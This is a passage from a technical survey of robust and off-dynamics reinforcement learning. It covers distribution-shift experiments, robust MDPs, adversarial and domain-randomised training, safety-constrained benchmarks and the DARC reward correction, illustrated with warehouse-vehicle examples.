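Suppose the goal is in the middle of the room and the trained policy drives right whenever the image shows the agent on the left. After the change, the frozen policy drives away from the goal in every episode. A detector that checks only the first image raises no more alarms than it did in training.

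Once the agent moves, the image moves the wrong way, but this does not identify the changed component. Suppose the camera and the starting positions are as before, but someone has connected the motors the wrong way round. The image shows "left" with probability 0.7, and a command to go right shifts the position in the image to the left, just as with the mirrored camera. If the room is symmetric, the two cases produce the same record of images and commands, however long the agent drives. In the mirrored-camera case, the initial states and the observation mechanism have changed, while in the reversed-motor case only the transitions have. An engineer would have to inspect the vehicle or add a sensor to know which part to repair.

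Wibowo and colleagues have no method for inferring from data which component changed. In their experiments, they know which one it was because they changed it themselves. They leave for future work the question of when such data can identify the changed component.

### Three methods and five changes

In the main experiment, Wibowo and colleagues trained each method on a 30 × 30 grid for 250 episodes, then changed one component and let the method keep learning for another 150. They ran every combination five times and measured success at reaching the goal. DQN (deep Q-network) learns a value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest one. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy and an estimate of how good each state is. PPO (proximal policy optimization) does the same but limits how much one update can change the policy.

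Their earlier version, which tested only DQN, with one run per condition, gives examples of these changes. In one condition, the agent started in a part of the grid it had never visited. In another, its local view was shifted by a few cells. In a third, rounding distorted the network's internal values. For the transition change, the obstacles and the goal moved. For the reward change, reaching the goal after a deadline, such as 26 steps, brought a large penalty.

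With the policy frozen, success collapsed under all five changes. The reward change does not alter a frozen policy's behaviour, so success probably fell in that case because late arrivals no longer counted as successes.

In the current version, where learning continues, DQN's mean success over all 400 episodes was 0.687 with no change, 0.616 with the transition change and 0.479 with the observation change. These averages understate the effects because they include the 250 episodes before the change. Over the last 150 episodes, mean success was 0.804 with the transition change and 0.440 with the observation change. The overall averages imply that it was close to 1 with no change.

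The table gives success at the end of the run, followed in brackets by a score for adaptation between 0 and 1.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | 0.484 (0.449) | 0.808 (0.716) | 0.624 (0.569) |
| Observation mechanism | 0.612 (0.530) | 0.652 (0.578) | 0.900 (0.733) |
| Policy implementation | 0.772 (0.756) | 0.784 (0.736) | 0.828 (0.777) |
| Transition dynamics | 0.912 (0.837) | 0.436 (0.446) | 0.404 (0.386) |
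| Reward mechanism | 0.684 (0.657) | 0.608 (0.605) | 0.620 (0.544) |

DQN adapted best to changed transitions and PPO adapted worst, but PPO adapted better than DQN to changed observations. An engineer who chose between them after testing only one of these changes would pick the method that adapted worse to the other. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that robustness to a change in one component does not establish robustness to a change in another.

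The individual differences are less certain, because results varied widely across the five runs in several conditions and some gaps between methods are small by comparison. A2C and PPO had more room to improve when the change came, with success of about 0.81 and 0.73, against 0.96 for DQN. PPO's mean success rose slightly after the observation change, from 0.733 to 0.756. Continued learning could hide some of the damage, so the comparison with runs without a change matters.

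The measure of success also reacts slowly, because it is a moving average over 50 episodes. One episode can change it by at most 0.02, so the paper's "immediate" effect of a change cannot exceed 0.02. DQN reached this limit after the initial-state change, which means the first episode after the change failed in all five runs. If an agent had always succeeded before a change and always failed after it, its moving average would still have a mean of about 0.16 over the next 150 episodes, because it would include earlier successes at first.

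### A score that can favour the deeper fall

The adaptation score combines several quantities:

score = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / 150) · (1 − Δ_rec) · (1 − Z_end)].

Z_final combines the average success before and after the change, and Z_end is success at the end. T_rec is the number of episodes until success reaches a target of 0.90. Δ_rec is the rise in success from its lowest point after the change to Z_end. The denominator penalises slow recovery, and a larger Δ_rec reduces the penalty.

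This can give a higher score to an agent whose success rate fell further. Suppose two agents both have Z_final = 0.7, Z_end = 0.8 and T_rec = 100, but the first fell to a success rate of 0.6 before recovering and the second fell to 0. The first scores 0.68 and the second scores 0.73. In practice, a deeper fall usually also lowers the average success, which works against this effect. But a safety engineer would still want the lowest point reported separately, as Wibowo and colleagues do in their full results, because accidents are likely to cluster there.

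### Cameras, roads and disputed columns

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a larger benchmark, compared eight algorithms that learn from camera images and also found that none was best everywhere. The researchers trained each algorithm in a fixed scene and tested it without further learning on changed colours, lighting, camera positions, layouts and robot bodies, using five random seeds per task. Robust-Gymnasium, another benchmark, likewise found that performance losses differ between types of disturbance.

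In RL-ViGen, an algorithm with a network pretrained on photographs did best at indoor navigation but fell behind in driving scenes with changing rain and light. An algorithm trained on images with some spatial frequencies removed did best in those scenes. When the camera position changed greatly, nearly all the algorithms failed to generalise, except one that learns which pixels matter for its decisions.

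Wibowo and colleagues reinterpreted these results by component. They digitised the training scores from plots, so their calculated performance drops are approximate. The tests also do not always isolate one component. Every algorithm did poorly after moving from highways to narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts, but Yuan and colleagues ran those tests in heavy rain at sunset, so it is hard to attribute the poor performance to the road layout alone.

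The two groups also disagree about which component a new road layout changes. Yuan and colleagues write that changes in scene structure and robot body alter the action space and the transition probabilities. Wibowo and colleagues count a layout that is fixed at the start of an episode as part of the initial state. They reclassified a similar case, the new mazes in the *CROP* experiments, from a transition change in the earlier version of their paper to an initial-state change in the current one.

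Static backgrounds are just as debatable. If the state includes the background colour b, a new wall colour changes the distribution of initial states. If the state omits it, the observation mechanism is an average over colours,

p(o | s) = Σ p(b) p(o | s, b), summed over b,

and the same coat of paint changes p(o | s). Wibowo and colleagues use the first description. They report that none of the eleven experiments they classified changes the observation mechanism or the policy implementation, and they recommend more tests of both. At least part of the gap for observations comes from this choice, because two of the eleven experiments change background colours, or lighting and textures. A reader who leaves appearance out of the state would count these as tests of the observation mechanism.

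### Success and harm

The gridworld experiment measures whether the agent reaches its goal, but not what happens on the way. Under the earlier version's rules, an agent that moves into an obstacle stays in its cell and loses a step, so it can bump into obstacles repeatedly and still succeed. In a warehouse, each bump could breach the safety requirement.

The earlier version also proposes a rule for detecting unannounced changes. It flags a change when current performance falls below a chosen fraction of its recent average, for example 80 percent. If the engineer applies the rule to average returns, it would miss the change in the busy aisle of the toy warehouse, where the return drops by only about a tenth. If the engineer applies it to single crossings, every collision triggers it, because a crossing that ends in one has a return of −1.9. But the flag comes only after the vehicle has hit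 someone, and the rule also raises false alarms in the quiet aisle, where nothing has changed and 2 in 100 crossings end in a collision.

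## Worst-case policies and a simulated running robot under noise

The agents in the gridworld experiment learned from a change only after it had happened. In a warehouse, a vehicle that learns this way could injure someone before it adapts. Robust reinforcement learning prepares the policy for possible changes before deployment. The engineer specifies a set of transition models that the vehicle might encounter, called the uncertainty set, and the training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest return under the worst model in the set.

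Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the standard theory of such problems in 2005. A robust MDP replaces the single transition model P with a set 𝒫 and asks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π; P) ],

where J(π; P) is the expected return of π when the environment follows P. The minimum is inside the brackets, so the worst model can differ from one policy to the next. If the solution has the value v, the policy earns at least v on average under every model in the set. For models outside the set, the theory gives no lower limit.

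### Two routes and a one percent limit

Suppose a vehicle can choose between two routes. The fast route earns 10 if the vehicle arrives and −100 if it collides, which happens with probability p. The slow route earns 2 and carries no risk. The fast route is then worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p,

which is 8.9 at p = 0.01, 4.5 at p = 0.05 and −12 at p = 0.2. The two routes are worth the same at p ≈ 0.073.

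In the simulator p is 0.01, and the engineer allows for values up to 0.05. In the worst case the fast route is worth 4.5 and the slow route 2, so the robust policy takes the fast route. This choice is correct by the robust criterion, because the slow route is not worth more under any model in the set.

Now suppose the operator also requires, for safety, that at most 1 percent of crossings end in a collision. The robust policy breaches this requirement whenever p is above 0.01, including at values inside its set. At p = 0.05 it collides five times as often as allowed. The optimisation worked as intended, but its objective didn't include the requirement. If a holiday rush raises p to 0.2, which is outside the set, the frozen policy still takes the fast route and hits someone in one out of five crossings.

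The engineer could extend the set to 0.2. The fast route would then be worth −12 in the worst case, so the robust policy would switch to the slow route and meet the limit. But that switch depends on the reward values. If late deliveries made the slow route worth −15, the robust policy would take the fast route again, with a collision rate of up to 20 percent.

### The robust Bellman equation and rectangularity

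With only two routes, an engineer can compare worst cases by hand. In a longer task, an algorithm can work backwards from later states to earlier ones using the robust Bellman equation:

A worst-case policy chooses, in each state s, the action a with the highest expected return under the least favorable transition probabilities in the set 𝒫(s, a). The value of each state then satisfies V(s) = max_a min_{P(· | s, a) ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)), where R is the reward and γ is the discount factor.

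V(s) is the best return that the vehicle can guarantee from state s. For each action, the algorithm finds the next-state distribution that gives the lowest return, then selects the action whose lowest return is highest. If the set contains every distribution within a given total variation distance of the training model, the lowest-return distribution moves probability from the best next states to the worst one.

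To solve the equation, the algorithm starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Suppose two guesses differ by at most Δ in any state. Under any fixed distribution, the two sums differ by at most γΔ, and taking the minimum and the maximum cannot widen this gap. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1 percent of its original size.

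The method assumes rectangularity, which means that every state-action pair has its own set 𝒫(s, a) and the worst case can combine any choice from one set with any choice from another. The name comes from the simplest case, in which two uncertain probabilities each have their own interval and the possible pairs of values fill a rectangle.

Real uncertainties are often linked. Suppose the fast route runs through two aisles and a single crew works in one of them each day. The vehicle collides with probability 0.05 in the crew's aisle and never in the other, so the route has p = 0.05 and is worth 4.5 wherever the crew is. A rectangular set also includes the impossible case where the crew is in both aisles at once, which raises the collision probability to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 and lowers the route's worst-case value to about −0.7. The robust policy therefore takes the slow route, which is worth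 at least 2.5 less per crossing than the fast route actually is.

An advantage of rectangularity is that the worst case may differ from step to step, so the guarantee also covers a floor that gets wet halfway through a crossing, provided that the set contains both the dry and the wet transitions. Keeping the links between uncertainties makes the set more realistic but the problem much harder. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

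### Adversaries as a substitute for the exact worst case

A walking robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, so an algorithm cannot compute the minimum in every state. Adversarial training replaces this computation with a second learner. *RobustRLlib* includes several such methods. In RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), an adversary learns to reduce the robot's return by pushing it with forces of limited size. The robot's policy and the adversary train in alternating blocks. In ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), the adversary instead changes the robot's observations within a fixed radius.

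The limit on the adversary takes the place of the uncertainty set. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the library limits the RARL adversary to a force of 5 newtons on the foot. The adversary finds some harmful pattern of pushes within this limit, but it may miss the worst one. For any model P_adv that an adversary can produce within the set,

J(π; P_adv) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π; P).

The return against a trained adversary is therefore an optimistic estimate of the worst case, and a poorly trained adversary makes it more optimistic. In the two-route example, if the adversary had only learned to raise p to 0.03, the estimate of the fast route's worst-case value would be 6.7 instead of 4.5.

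A method called "robust" may also have its adversary turned off for some tasks. RAMBO, another method in the library, learns a model of the dynamics from recordings and uses an adversarial term to push the model towards transitions that lower the policy's value. The library sets this term's weight to zero for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot.

### A running robot with noisy sensors and motors

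Without a usable guarantee, researchers have to test policies under disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks with modules that alter what the agent observes, which action the environment executes, or the environment itself. One of the robots is HalfCheetah, which *EPOpt* (2016) describes as a flat, two-legged cheetah with eight body links that has to run forward as fast as possible. The policy controls it through six joint torques.

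Gu and colleagues trained PPO, one of the three standard methods in the gridworld experiment, on HalfCheetah without noise. During testing, they added zero-mean Gaussian noise to either the observations or the actions. They used three random seeds for their single-robot experiments.

| Noise during testing | Standard deviation | Average return | Share of noise-free return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5751 | 100% |
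| Observations | 0.10 | 901 | 16% |
| Observations | 0.15 | 616 | 11% |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3790 | 66% |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3072 | 53% |

Gu and colleagues report that performance drops especially quickly when the training process did not include the noise.

The table compares sensor noise and motor noise at equal standard deviations, but these are not equally strong disturbances, so the comparison doesn't establish that the robot is more sensitive to faulty sensors than to faulty motors. Suppose a joint's angle varies by 0.4 radians during a normal stride and its speed varies by 20 radians per second. Noise of 0.10 is then a quarter of the normal variation in the angle but only 0.5% of that in the speed. The policy can also amplify an error. If its torque command changes by 3 units per radian, an error of 0.10 in the angle becomes an error of 0.30 in the command, three times the noise that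 the researchers added directly to the actions.

*RobustRLlib* offers a partial solution, a noise option that scales with the usual spread of each sensor reading. This makes noise on different sensors comparable, but it doesn't make sensor noise comparable with motor noise. Another of the library's experiments shows that the measured size of a change can be a poor guide to its effect on a policy. A two-armed robot had to insert a battery into a computer mouse using camera images. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13 percent but reduced the policy's score to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much and had almost no effect on the score.

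The two kinds of noise also relate differently to a robust MDP. Noise on the actions enters after the policy has chosen a command, so averaging over the noise ε gives a new transition model,

P̃(s′ | s, a) = average over ε of P(s′ | s, a + ε),

which an engineer can include in 𝒫. Noise on the observations leaves P unchanged. In the scheme of Wibowo and colleagues it belongs to the observation mechanism, a separate component. A robust MDP in the form of 2005 assumes that the policy sees the true state, so even an exact solution would guarantee nothing about the kind of noise that caused the largest drops in the table. PPO has no such guarantee to begin with, so the experiment does not test the theory.

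The numbers in the table are also averages over random noise. Gu and colleagues define their objective as the expected return under a given disruption, without a minimum over a set of disruptions. In another test, they let a large language model choose noise between 0.2 and 0.8 for the observations of a four-legged robot. PPO's return dropped more under this noise than under uniform random noise from the same range. Tests with random noise can therefore understate how much a deliberate disturbance of the same size would reduce return.

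Noise can also help during training. When Gu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the reward during training and then tested PPO without noise, its return rose from 5751 to 6812. Reward noise needed this different procedure because it cannot change what a frozen policy does. With so few seeds, part of the increase could be due to chance.

An engineer cannot tell from a return of 901 whether the robot ran slowly and steadily or kept tumbling. Gu and colleagues did test two safe learning methods, CRPO and PCRPO, on a walking robot with a cost limit, adding noise to the actions or to the safety cost that the agent observes. CRPO quickly got worse under these disruptions, while PCRPO was more robust and even did better with noise than without it. However, noise with mean 0 is a mild test of a cost sensor, because the errors largely cancel over a long run. A sensor that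 reads 0.01 too low at every step understates the total cost by 10 over 1,000 steps.

### Disturbances that a method was not designed for

PPO is not designed to handle disturbances, so its failure under noise doesn't show how much robust methods help. The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 disturbances in walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle tasks. The researchers trained every algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per disturbance. They rescaled the results so that 0 and 100 match fixed reference scores for each task, such as those of a random policy and an expert.

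The disturbances come in four levels. For the running and walking robots, the mildest changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 percent and the most severe by 40 percent. Both the robust and the standard methods got worse as the disturbances grew, and the robust methods' average lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

The training ranges may explain part of this. One of the robust methods uses domain randomisation, and for the running and walking robots the library varies the simulator's physical parameters by at most 10 percent in training. The mildest test is therefore at the edge of this method's training range, and the other three are outside it.

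A second experiment on the hopper tested whether methods work only against the disturbances they were designed for. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics, its intended target, and also under delays in execution. A version of ATLA designed for altered observations did best under observation noise and also under action noise. Among the methods that learn from fixed recordings, the leader varied with the type of disturbance. The library's general conclusion is that the disturbance a method is meant to address does not reliably predict its strengths, and that the ranking depends on the task and on how the tester produces the disturbance.

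The ATLA methods also trained for longer than the other PPO-based methods, about 5 million steps compared with 2 million, so some of ATLA's advantage could come from the extra training. The library follows ATLA's official settings here, and the original ATLA experiments used the same unequal budgets.

Real disturbances also occur together. For the hopper, the researchers combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, torque noise and delays, using ranges from a system for controlling humanoid robots. They tested only the strongest method that learns by interaction and the strongest that learns from recordings. Both fell below half their normal score. Delays of one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds, were enough to cut the hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a delayed command makes a balancing robot fall.

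### A safety limit inside the worst case

A proponent of robust methods could reply that the two-route policy breached its limit only because the engineer left the limit out of the problem. A robust constrained MDP includes it:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J_R(π; P) ], subject to [ max over P in 𝒫 of J_C(π; P) ] ≤ d.

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total safety cost, and d is the limit on that cost. An exact solution guarantees that the expected cost stays within d under every model in the set, which answers the objection for disturbances inside the set. This is only a level I guarantee, because it applies to the average over many runs.

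In the two-route example, let the set again include values of p up to 0.05, with a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per crossing. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit. A policy that takes the fast route at random with probability q has 0.05q expected collisions per crossing in the worst case, so the best solution is q = 0.2. The vehicle then takes the fast route in one crossing out of five, and the risk on each of those crossings may be as high as 5 percent. An operator who wants every crossing to stay below 1 percent has to impose the limit on each route separately, which leaves only the slow one.

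| Largest p in the set | Choice without the limit | Its worst-case collision rate | Choice with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Fast | 1% | Fast |
| 0.05 | Fast | 5% | Fast in one crossing out of five |
| 0.20 | Slow | 0% | Slow |

On ordinary days, when p is 0.01, always taking the fast route meets the limit and earns 8.9 per crossing, compared with about 3.4 for the mixed policy and 2 for the slow route. The warehouse gives up the extra earnings to guard against days when p is 0.05. If p rises to 0.2, which is outside the set in the second row, the mixed policy has 0.04 expected collisions per crossing, four times the limit.

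A larger set can also leave no solution. If the engineer allows for a collision probability of 2 percent on the slow route, neither route meets the 1 percent limit in the worst case, and the vehicle needs another option, such as staying at the loading bay.

The constraint also makes the computation harder, because the model that minimises the return may differ from the one that maximises the cost. For example, a worker who keeps waving the vehicle back greatly lowers its return without causing harm, while one who steps out from behind a shelf can cause a collision. If an algorithm subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and solves one robust Bellman equation, it finds the worst model for that combination. That model can be less severe than the two separate worst cases.

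### Opening a drawer within the joint limits

Methods based on neural networks only approximate such a solution. *RobustRLlib* includes two of them, RAMU and SPiDR. RAMU varies the possible next states and applies a risk measure to the reward and the cost, so that bad outcomes count for more. SPiDR trains in simulators with different physical parameters and compares their predictions of the next state. Where the predictions differ, it adds a penalty to the safety cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends on the unknown parameters.

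The library compares both with standard PPO and with two robust versions of PPO that have no safety limit. In one task, a robot arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 0.30 metres. The arm accumulates a safety cost related to its joint limits, and an episode counts as safe if the total stays below 20. The researchers tested 14 conditions outside the training ranges. For example, the cabinet's mass varied by up to 20 percent in training and by 40 percent in testing.

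SPiDR and PPO with domain randomisation each opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84 percent of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation never did. The result was similar in a second task, where a humanoid robot had to walk. Under the two policies with the highest returns, the robot stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

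Unlike the policy in the two-route example, SPiDR thus did not give up any success on the drawer task. How much a safety limit reduces performance depends on whether the task can be done well safely, and here the arm could open the drawer without exceeding the budget.

The result does not show how much of SPiDR's safety comes from preparing for the worst case, because the comparison includes no method with a safety limit but no provision for disturbances. The domain-randomised policy was not trained to respect the joint limits. Whether SPiDR's 84 percent is safe enough depends on the requirement. It would fail a requirement that 95 percent of episodes stay within the budget. Because the test conditions were outside the training ranges, even an exact robust solution for those ranges would not have guaranteed safety in the test.

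### Who chooses the set

The library describes robust safe methods as meeting a cost limit across a "prescribed" set of dynamics, so someone has to choose that set. The theory takes the set, 𝒫, as given, but in practice its size is often a setting of the algorithm. RFQI, a method that learns from recordings, uses all transition models within a certain total variation of the recorded data. The library lists this radius among the hyperparameters, with the learning rates, and sets it to 0.5 for the hopper and 0.3 for HalfCheetah. If total variation has its usual definition, a radius of 0.5 allows the worst case to redirect half of the probability at every step. For the drawer and humanoid tasks, the library takes the training ranges from another team's work on moving humanoid robots from simulation to reality. These choices are reasonable in a benchmark, but an engineer who has to defend a safety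 claim needs reasons that apply to the actual machine and building.

Data can supply some of these limits. If the vehicle completes about 300 independent crossings of the fast route without a collision, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 0.01 under the conditions of those crossings. If all the crossings took place in the quiet season, they don't limit p during the holiday rush. The engineer can include the rush in the set and accept the slow route all year, or exclude it from the operational design domain and have someone take the vehicle out of service when the rush begins.

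## Adapting a policy to a robot with different dynamics

If the vehicle can collect some data in the changed environment, the engineer can correct the policy for the transitions the vehicle meets there instead of relying on an uncertainty set chosen in advance. *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (Eysenbach, 2020) gives the example of a car that has learned to accelerate hard and cut corners on a dry racetrack. On an icy public road, the same driving may send it into oncoming traffic. Practice is harder to get on the ice, so the aim is to learn mostly on the racetrack and still drive well on the ice.

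Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, call the environment where experience is easier to collect the source domain and the other the target domain. The two have the same states, actions, rewards and starting distribution, but different transitions. Their method, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), trains the policy in the source domain but changes the reward so that the policy avoids actions that work only there.

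### A correction to the reward

With the source's transitions, the trajectory formula given earlier becomes

q(τ) = μ0(s0) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p_source(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The desired distribution uses the target's transitions and gives more weight to trajectories with a high reward:

p(τ) ∝ μ0(s0) × ∏ₜ p_target(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)).

Training brings q as close to p as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over trajectories drawn from q. The starting distributions cancel, which leaves

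KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Δr(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ) ] + constant,

where

Δr(s, a, s′) = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a).

Minimising the divergence means maximising the sum in the brackets. The term −log π rewards variety in the policy's actions, and several standard algorithms already include it. The only new term is Δr, which the algorithm adds to the reward at every step.

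Suppose braking stops the vehicle in front of a shelf with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.1 in the real warehouse, and otherwise the vehicle slides past the shelf. Each simulated stop then gets a correction of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and each simulated slide gets +2.2. Stops are nine times as common as slides in the simulator, so the average correction for braking there is −1.76. The average is never positive, because it equals minus the KL divergence between the two sets of transition probabilities. The policy does best with actions that have the same results in both domains.

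### Two classifiers instead of a model

The formula contains transition probabilities, which are hard to learn for a robot with many joints. DARC estimates only their ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a recorded transition came from the target are

p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′) = [p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)] × [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)].

The last factor gives the odds for someone who knows the state and action but not the result. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

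Δr = log [p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′)] − log [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)].

One classifier estimates the first term from the whole transition, and another estimates the second from the state and action alone.

Suppose the robot stops in 900 of 1,000 recorded braking attempts in the simulator and in 10 of 100 in the warehouse. The odds that a recorded stop came from the warehouse (target) rather than the simulator (source) are 10 to 900, with a logarithm of −4.5. For a braking attempt with an unknown result, the odds are 100 to 1,000, with a logarithm of −2.3. The difference is −2.2, as before. With the first classifier alone, the penalty would be 4.5, and more than half of it would only reflect the smaller amount of warehouse data. When Eysenbach and colleagues left out the second classifier, the results were considerably worse.

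In most of the experiments, the algorithm runs the current policy for ten steps in the source domain for every step in the target domain. It updates both classifiers, adds Δr to the source rewards and trains the policy on the source data. It uses the target data only to train the classifiers. Because there are so few target data, it also adds noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent overfitting.

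### Robots with a disabled joint

The researchers tested DARC on four tasks with simulated source and target domains. In three of them, the robot (an arm, a half cheetah or a four-legged "ant") had one joint that worked in the source but produced no torque in the target. The researchers chose the joint whose loss most reduced the performance of a policy trained only in the source. In the fourth task, the half cheetah earned rewards for running either forwards or backwards, but the target had a wall about 3 metres behind it.

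Policies that ignored the change performed poorly on all four tasks. On three of them, DARC matched or exceeded the final return of ordinary reinforcement learning in the target, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. The experiments used three random seeds. On the arm and the half cheetah with a disabled joint, the simpler approach of training a policy in the source and then further in the target did as well as DARC. Methods that learn a model of the dynamics also worked on simpler robots, but did badly on the ant, whose task has 111 dimensions.

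For the arm, the researchers also recorded Δr during training. They left the correction out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps, and Δr fell steadily as the policy came to rely on the joint that would not work in the target. Once they included the correction, Δr rose, reaching zero after about a million steps. By then, the classifiers could no longer distinguish the policy's source transitions from target transitions.

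### Avoiding a difference and compensating for it

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's return in the target domain falls short of the best possible by at most 4Rmax√(ε/2). Returns include the bonus for varied actions, Rmax is the largest return of any trajectory, and ε is an upper limit on the total KL divergence between the two domains' transitions along the policy's path. If returns lie between 0 and Rmax, the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.125, and one braking attempt in the example above adds 1.76 to the divergence.

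The proof also assumes that the best policy for the target earns a similar return in the source. This excludes tasks in which the robot has to compensate for a change it cannot avoid, such as the paper's archery example. An archer practises outdoors, where the wind carries arrows about a metre to the right, and competes indoors. The best angle is 0.8 degrees to the left outdoors and straight ahead indoors. The wind affects every shot equally, so the average Δr is the same for all angles and cannot change which one is best. A policy that maximises the average corrected reward outdoors would still aim left. The paper recovers the indoor angle only by averaging exponentiated rewards, and reports that the ordinary average gave no meaningful results.

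Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, found a similar weakness in robots. They disabled a joint in the source instead of the target, and in other tests they increased the target's gravity by half. The table shows average returns.

| Robot and change | DARC in source | DARC in target | Best policy in target | DARAIL in target |
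|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, joint disabled in source | 6995 | 4133 | 8543 | 7067 |
| HalfCheetah, stronger gravity | 4897 | 653 | 6894 | 4093 |
| Ant, stronger gravity | 2170 | 1587 | 5320 | 3472 |
| Walker2d, stronger gravity | 4130 | 257 | 4254 | 4409 |

Stronger gravity affects almost every movement, so the policy cannot simply switch to movements that work the same way in both domains. Guo and colleagues' method, DARAIL, adds a second stage that treats the state sequences that DARC produced in the source as demonstrations. It trains a new policy to reproduce them under the target's dynamics, using different actions where necessary.

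### A skid that the simulator cannot produce

DARC needs data from the target domain and a reward that is the same in both domains. The reward can differ even when only the dynamics seem to have changed, as *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For example, if a vehicle is rewarded for the distance it covers in each step, the same command in the same state earns less on a slippery floor.

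A further assumption is that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source:

p_target(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⟹ p_source(s′ | s, a) > 0.

Suppose the simulated wheels always grip, so hard braking stops the vehicle with probability 1, but on the real floor hard braking makes the vehicle skid into a worker with probability 0.3. The correction for a skid would be infinite because p_source is zero, but the algorithm never applies it because the policy trains on source data, which contain no skids. The algorithm corrects only the successful stops, by ln(0.7/1) = −0.36. If the reward for hitting a worker is −100, hard braking on the real floor loses 30 points on average, but the correction subtracts only 0.36. The correction would be the same if the vehicle skidded across an empty floor instead of into a worker.

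Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise to the simulator when the source is not random enough, but this can satisfy the assumption and still change little. If one simulated braking attempt in 1,000 ends in a skid, the collision reward and the correction together subtract only about 0.45 points on average. Importance weighting would count each simulated skid 300 times (0.3 / 0.001) and so subtract the full 30 points on average. However, such large weights are often numerically unstable, and importance weighting performed poorly in the researchers' experiments.

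The half cheetah with the wall also violates the assumption, because the robot can bounce off the wall only in the target. DARC still succeeded, because the violation is less harmful here. The robot can never pass through the wall in the target, so every simulated step through it gets a large penalty, and the robot can earn its reward by running the other way.

*Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (2024) addresses missing transitions by creating synthetic ones, which are weighted averages of source and target transitions. To cover the skid, the method would need at least one recorded skid, and even then the average of a stop and a skid may be a motion that no real vehicle makes.

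### Later methods and a common benchmark

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *ODRL*, the first benchmark for this problem, because researchers had often tested their methods only in environments they had made themselves. In the main comparison, each method had a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, which differed from the source in friction, gravity, joints, body shape or maze layout. No method was best everywhere. DARC was one of only two that did comparatively well at controlling a robot hand with restricted joints or shortened fingers, and no method achieved meaningful returns in the mazes. A standard algorithm trained on the combined source and target data did well on many tasks. A policy's return in the source did not reliably predict its return in the target.

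DARC now serves mainly as a baseline, and many newer methods learn from small, fixed sets of target recordings. *MOBODY* (2025) learns a model of the target's transitions from source data and a target dataset 1/200 as large, so that the policy can also practise moves for which the two domains differ. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to source transitions with close neighbours in the target data, as an alternative to using classifiers. *DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) still allows limited interaction with the target. It estimates the mismatch with a diffusion model, which generates the next state by gradually removing noise, and reports better results than existing methods.

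These methods need little target data, but small datasets can miss rare accidents. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 5,000 target transitions per task, which is five full-length runs of the half cheetah. If an accident happens in one run out of ten, the probability that five independent runs include none is 0.59. Like Lyu and colleagues' work, the paper evaluates policies by rescaled return and doesn't count harmful events separately, so an accident missing from the data would lower the method's score only if it happened in testing and reduced the return.

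### Training on many simulators at once

If no target data exist yet, engineers often use domain randomisation. As *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) describes, the simulator typically draws new parameters, such as masses or textures, for each training episode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, writes the objective as

max over π of E_ξ[ J(π; ξ) ],

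where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters, the context in the terms used earlier. As in robust reinforcement learning, the policy gets no data from the target before it has to act there. But the objective is the average return over contexts instead of the lowest, so a good average can hide a dangerous context.

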